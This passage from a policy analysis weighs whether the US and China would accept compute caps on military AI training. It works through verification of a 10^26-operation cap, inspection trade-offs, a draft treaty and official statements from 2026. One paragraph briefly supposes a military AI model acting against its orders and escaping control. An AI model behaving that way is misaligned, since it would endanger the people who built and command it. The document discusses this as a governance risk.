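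| Political Declaration (November 2023 version) | How militaries build, test and use AI | No | Covered, except civilian intelligence agencies | None | Drafted | Did not endorse |
| Seoul Blueprint (September 2024) | Use in nuclear decisions; otherwise nothing specific | No | Covered | None | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Lima statement (November 2024) | Use in the decision to fire nuclear weapons | No | Covered | None | Affirmed | Affirmed |
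| UN resolutions on autonomous weapons (2023 to 2025) | Nothing; they request reports and talks | No | Covered | None | In favor in 2023 and 2024, against in 2025 | Abstained in 2023 and 2025 |
| UN resolutions on military AI (2024 and 2025) | Nothing; they request a report and talks | No | Covered | None | In favor in 2024, against in 2025 | Almost certainly in favor in 2025 |
| UN resolution 80/23 on nuclear command (December 2025) | Use, and to some extent design, of nuclear command systems | No | Covered | None, but it requests published policies | Against | Abstained |
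| A Coruña "Pathways to Action" (February 2026) | Nothing specific | No | Covered | None | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| Shenzhen understanding (November 2026) | Use in major military actions, by Bessent's account | No | Covered | None | Announced by Bessent | Absent from its readout |

A military could train a model of any size without violating any of these texts. The Political Declaration and resolution 80/23 come closest to limiting development because they affect how engineers design a system. The Seoul Blueprint, by contrast, states that responsible use will not hamper research.

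For both governments, who wrote a text and in which forum seems to have mattered more than what it required. The United States endorsed the Seoul Blueprint, then declined a similar text in A Coruña under a different president. China endorsed the Hague text but not the two later summit texts, which were only slightly more demanding.

### A cap of 10^26 operations on a classified cluster

Suppose the two governments forbid training runs above 10^26 operations, with no exception for defense programs, and the Pentagon owns a classified data center with 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips. During training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic rate for an H100 is about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, some 40 percent of its peak. Together the chips perform

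25,000 × 4 × 10^14 = 10^19 operations per second.

A run that uses all of them reaches the cap after

10^26 ÷ 10^19 = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days.

Chinese analysts could easily find the building, because it would draw about 25 megawatts and satellites reliably detect such sites above about 10. From the power lines and cooling equipment, they could estimate the number of chips and calculate that the site could perform at most about 3 × 10^26 training operations a year. But they could not see whether the chips were answering intelligence officers' questions, simulating aircraft or training a model far above the cap. A steady load for months would suggest training, because demand from users rises and falls during the day, but an operator could hide that daily variation by running dummy work at night.

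A limit on chips would be easier to verify. A site with fewer than about 8,000 H100s could not reach 10^26 operations within a year, so inspectors would only need to count the chips. But the armed forces would also lose computing power for permitted work, and they could try to link several small sites. Scher and colleagues describe another option, which is to require slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, and inspectors could check the cables without seeing any data. This would work less well against reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its training time producing answers, as it would in ordinary use.

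The cap would affect the two countries differently. The largest American training runs are already close to 10^27 operations, so American companies would immediately have to stop training their biggest models. But the Pentagon could keep using models from before the agreement, while the PLA could not get new Chinese models of the same size. Beijing would have reason to see this as a way to freeze the American lead. The freeze would be temporary. If better methods kept reducing the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a new model trained with 10^26 operations would match an old one trained with 10^27 after about two years.

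A training limit is worth more than a promise about use, such as the one in Lima, but is much harder to accept. It restricts a military from the first day by keeping it from getting systems it might want, while a promise about use does not restrict a government until a crisis. A leader could break such a promise in minutes. Breaking a training limit takes months and leaves traces in electricity use and chip purchases, so the rival has some chance to notice and respond.

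### Why inspections are hard to accept

Rivals seldom agree to limit their arms, even though arming often leaves both considerably poorer and no safer. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) attributes this to the difficulty of inspection. Each government needs to see enough of its rival's programs to be sure that the rival is complying. But inspectors who see too much make the rival less secure, because they could use what they learn against it. In many cases, no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough.

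How much inspection a government needs depends on what its rival could gain by cheating. In a simple model, cheating does not pay if

probability of detection > gain ÷ (gain + loss),

where the gain is what a government wins by cheating undetected and the loss is what it suffers if the other side catches it. If a secret weapon is worth 10 points and exposure costs 30, a 25 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If the weapon is worth 60, the chance must be above 67 percent. Officials in both countries believe that advanced AI could shift the military balance, so they would attach a high value to a secret training run and would want very thorough inspections of each other.

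Information that shows inspectors a state is complying can also expose its other capabilities or suggest targets, as Vaynman explained in a seminar summarized in the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*. One case Coe and Vaynman study is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection mission there to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Any government that Washington asks to admit inspectors can cite this case.

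The arms control agreements that succeeded often covered weapons the other side could already see. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers each had. Satellites could count most of these, so neither country had to disclose much more. Large data centers are also visible from space, but satellite images cannot show whether they comply with a training limit. To prove that a classified cluster had trained nothing above the limit, the Pentagon or the PLA might have to show records of the cluster's work, which could reveal which models its analysts use and how heavily they rely on them.

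The 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles offers a partial solution. It let American and Soviet inspectors watch the gates of each other's former missile factories for thirteen years. They could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and x-ray some of them, but they could not enter the factories. Inspectors at the gate of a classified data center could count the chips that went in and out and measure the power supply. Scher and colleagues think these checks would give useful clues, but that real assurance would also require tamper-proof cameras, monitoring devices on the chips, or inspectors inside the building.

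### Technologies that are hard to tell apart

Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone does not explain why governments can limit some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) proposes two measures that better explain the difference. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. If they are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look closely to find a violation. *Integration* is how widely a country's economy and armed forces use the technology. If it is widely used, close inspection exposes many things that have nothing to do with the agreement.

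Vaynman and Volpe tested these ideas across modern weapons technologies and found strong support for them, but they stress that many other factors affect whether states cooperate. They expect agreements to be hardest where distinguishability is low and integration is high. A battleship is easy to tell from a freighter and has no civilian use, which helped the naval powers limit battleships in 1922. AI training is close to the opposite extreme. A company training a model to write software uses the same chips, and mostly the same methods, as an army training one to plan air strikes. Armed forces also use AI in intelligence, logistics and personnel management, so an inspector examining a military cluster could learn about all of these.

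The theory is less discouraging for a cap that applies to military and civilian training alike. Inspectors would only have to measure the size of a training run, without determining its purpose. The nuclear test ban similarly covers all nuclear explosions, so nobody has to judge whether a government set one off to test a warhead or to dig a canal.

If a treaty exempted defense programs, inspectors would have to establish the purpose of a training run, which is much harder than establishing its size. A treaty that covers defense programs is easier to verify in this respect, but it would require inspectors to enter the places where AI is most closely connected to military secrets.

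### Military sites in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence until they know how to control it. Their draft treaty of November 2025 limits both armed forces and companies, but they write that militaries and intelligence agencies "may not want any monitoring of their data centers". They therefore allow lighter inspections at sensitive sites, with more automated equipment, less physical access for foreigners and stricter security rules for those who enter. They acknowledge that other governments might consider this unfair.

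The lighter treatment covers only chip monitoring. A military that wanted to train a new model with more than 10^22 operations would still have to give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all of the training data, including any classified intelligence reports. A defense ministry would probably avoid such runs and use older models.

Any further training of a model that predates the agreement could use at most 10^23 operations, a tenth of the cap for new models. A military could still train an older commercial model on a large collection of secret reports, which might take 6 × 10^21 operations. It could not train the model extensively with reinforcement learning in a war simulator, because ten million long practice plans would take about sixteen times the limit.

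The draft also requires each state to report the location, type and number of chips in every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s, and to update the list every 90 days. Another article allows states to use sabotage or, as a last resort, military force against a project that breaks the rules. Defense ministries would see that the list of sites could also serve as a list of targets. The drafters partly intend this, since they want each side to know that the other could disable its chips if it tried to break out of the treaty. This vulnerability makes the threat of enforcement credible, but Coe and Vaynman would expect a military to refuse it.

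A state that suspected a hidden military project could ask for a challenge inspection, with access to the site within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The procedure is modeled on a stronger one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. The veto would make the draft easier for both governments to accept, but in the most important cases, where one suspected the other of hiding a project, it would have to rely on its spies and on whistleblowers.

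Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead in AI, that verification might leak sensitive information, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. A much shorter appeal from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public supports it. The appeal makes no exception for armed forces, but it does not explain how anyone would inspect them.

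### Official reactions to calls for a slowdown

Neither government appears to have responded publicly to the draft treaty, but both commented on a milder proposal. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down how quickly they make their models more capable. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Asked about this the next day, Trump acknowledged a need for some regulation but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said would not happen. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) quotes his reason for wanting to stay ahead of China: "whoever wins AI wins."

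Trump did not soften this position when Xi came to Washington later that month. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", in contrast even to Xi. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump and his allies saw the developers' warnings as overblown or self-serving. Garekar also considers significant international cooperation unlikely before a major incident.

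Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun commented twice. On September 14 he said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He was more receptive the next day, saying that the speed of AI development made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). He added that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel. He also pointed to a new version of China's AI safety framework, released that Monday, which updates its classification of risks and recommends countermeasures.

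Guo left more room for an agreement than Trump did, but he did not say that China would slow down or accept a cap. None of the quoted remarks mentions defense programs. Trump objected to falling behind China, which is a good argument against slowing down alone but a much weaker one against a limit that would also slow China. Still, he gave no sign that he would welcome a mutual limit, and since he will not slow companies down, he is unlikely to make an exception for the Pentagon's suppliers.

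### Reasons to expect a refusal

Both governments expect military advantages from AI and have made leadership in it a national goal. Lonergan cites Trump's remark about winning and China's latest economic plan, which aims for the "commanding heights" in science and technology. A mutual limit would leave each side about where it stands, so it has little appeal to a government that expects to do better by racing. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who described a tension between the shared benefits of a deal and each side's wish for the best possible position. On this view, the verification questions that experts work on arise only once both governments are willing in principle to make a deal.

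Each side also has more specific objections. In 2025 the American delegation at the UN objected to global control over AI and American warfighters. A training limit on the Pentagon would control both, even if the United States negotiated it only with China. China has resisted limits on development since its 2018 paper in Geneva. An equal cap would respect its demand for equal rights to develop AI, but Chinese developers are still trying to catch up with American ones.

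NIPP, an American research institute skeptical of arms control, argued in 2026 that hostile governments do not limit the capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It added that the United States tends to keep complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The strategist Colin Gray, whom the institute cites, made a related argument in 1992 that the hostility that makes rivals need arms control also prevents them from agreeing to it, so only states friendly enough not to need it can agree.

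This goes too far as a general rule. The United States and the Soviet Union were hostile and heavily armed when they banned intermediate-range missiles, and the 1991 START treaty required each to phase out thousands of warheads. But the complaint about slow enforcement has some basis. In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of violating the missile treaty, but it did not withdraw until 2019. A five-year delay would be disastrous under a training limit, because the cluster in the example above could exceed the limit in less than four months.

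### Reasons to expect acceptance

Leaders in both countries would want to keep control of their own armed forces even if they had no trust in each other. Nobody can reliably predict what a much larger model will be able to do, and a military model that acted against its orders would first endanger the country that built it. Lonergan observes that China also sees AI as a risk to the security of the Communist Party, which gives Chinese leaders another reason to fear systems they cannot control. Xi called for human control over AI in September and November 2026.

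Fear of losing control of AI is the best reason to hope for a limit, because only that fear would make a government want to restrain its own military even if its rival did not. But it leads to a treaty only if leaders take the danger seriously and doubt they could handle it alone. Trump has dismissed warnings about this danger. Chinese officials take them more seriously in public, but have so far responded with national safety rules and UN discussions.

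The 2026 summits are weaker evidence of whether either government would accept training limits. Lonergan reports that before the Washington summit, Bessent described the purpose of the incident channel as "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Any training limit would require such transparency, but a government can warn its rival about an accident and still refuse to let inspectors into its data centers.

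The concentration of the chip industry makes a limit more practical. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines needed to print them. They expect that even secret government programs bought their chips through channels that investigators could trace. This is more reassuring about the Pentagon than about the PLA, which can increasingly buy chips designed and made in China. Tracking those chips would require inspectors at Chinese factories, and China would surely ask for the same access to American suppliers.

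Because both militaries rely on models that companies train, the two governments would give up little at first by extending training limits on companies to defense programs. But this holds only if they have already agreed to limit their companies, and Trump's response in September shows that Washington is far from doing so.

Jane Vaynman argues in her 2026 book, summarized in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, that political uncertainty inside a country, for example during a leadership transition or social unrest, can create an opportunity for arms control between adversaries. The next American president, who takes office in January 2029, might fear AI more than Trump does, but Chinese negotiators would have to consider whether that president's successor would keep any agreement.

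### What refusing weak texts predicts

A government that rejects three days of talks in Geneva on a weak text could still reasonably accept a strong agreement that admits inspectors to its military data centers. A weak text with many signatories offers the government almost nothing, because its rival may not sign and nobody can check whether the signatories are complying. Even a small drawback, such as a principle that critics could later quote against its forces, is then enough reason to refuse. A strong agreement has far larger drawbacks, but it also restrains the rival.

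Both governments have rejected limits on nuclear weapons and later accepted others, so their refusals were a good guide to policy over the next few years but not over the next few decades. In 1982 the United States voted against General Assembly resolutions calling for a nuclear freeze. Five years later Ronald Reagan signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which eliminated nearly 2,700 of them and let inspectors verify the result. China called the first nuclear test ban, in 1963, a fraud, but signed a much stricter one in 1996. Each reversal followed an important change. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in Moscow before the 1987 treaty, and China had built up its arsenal and finished testing before it signed the 1996 ban.

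Governments also sign treaties to gain an advantage. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), policymakers have often pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time, as the Nixon administration did with the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. Washington might one day propose a training limit to keep a lead, or Beijing might propose one to avoid falling further behind. The difficulty would be finding a cap that both considered advantageous, or a danger that worried them more than their relative position.

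The votes and signatures in the table are therefore weak evidence of what either government would do if its rival offered a strict, reciprocal limit. Officials' statements about AI itself are better evidence, and they suggest that both governments would refuse for now. Trump's remarks in September were directly about the pace of development. China has been reluctant to restrict development since at least 2018, through several changes in its relations with Washington.

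A smaller step would test the two governments' willingness to accept limits more fairly than a full treaty. Scher and colleagues describe one possible path to their proposed agreement, starting with a joint declaration on prohibited uses of AI. Next, the two governments would open secure channels between senior officials, notify each other before training runs above an agreed size, and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including data center locations. The United States and China made a start on the declaration with the Lima statement, and they have agreed to set up a channel for incidents. They have not agreed to give notice of any training run, civilian or military.
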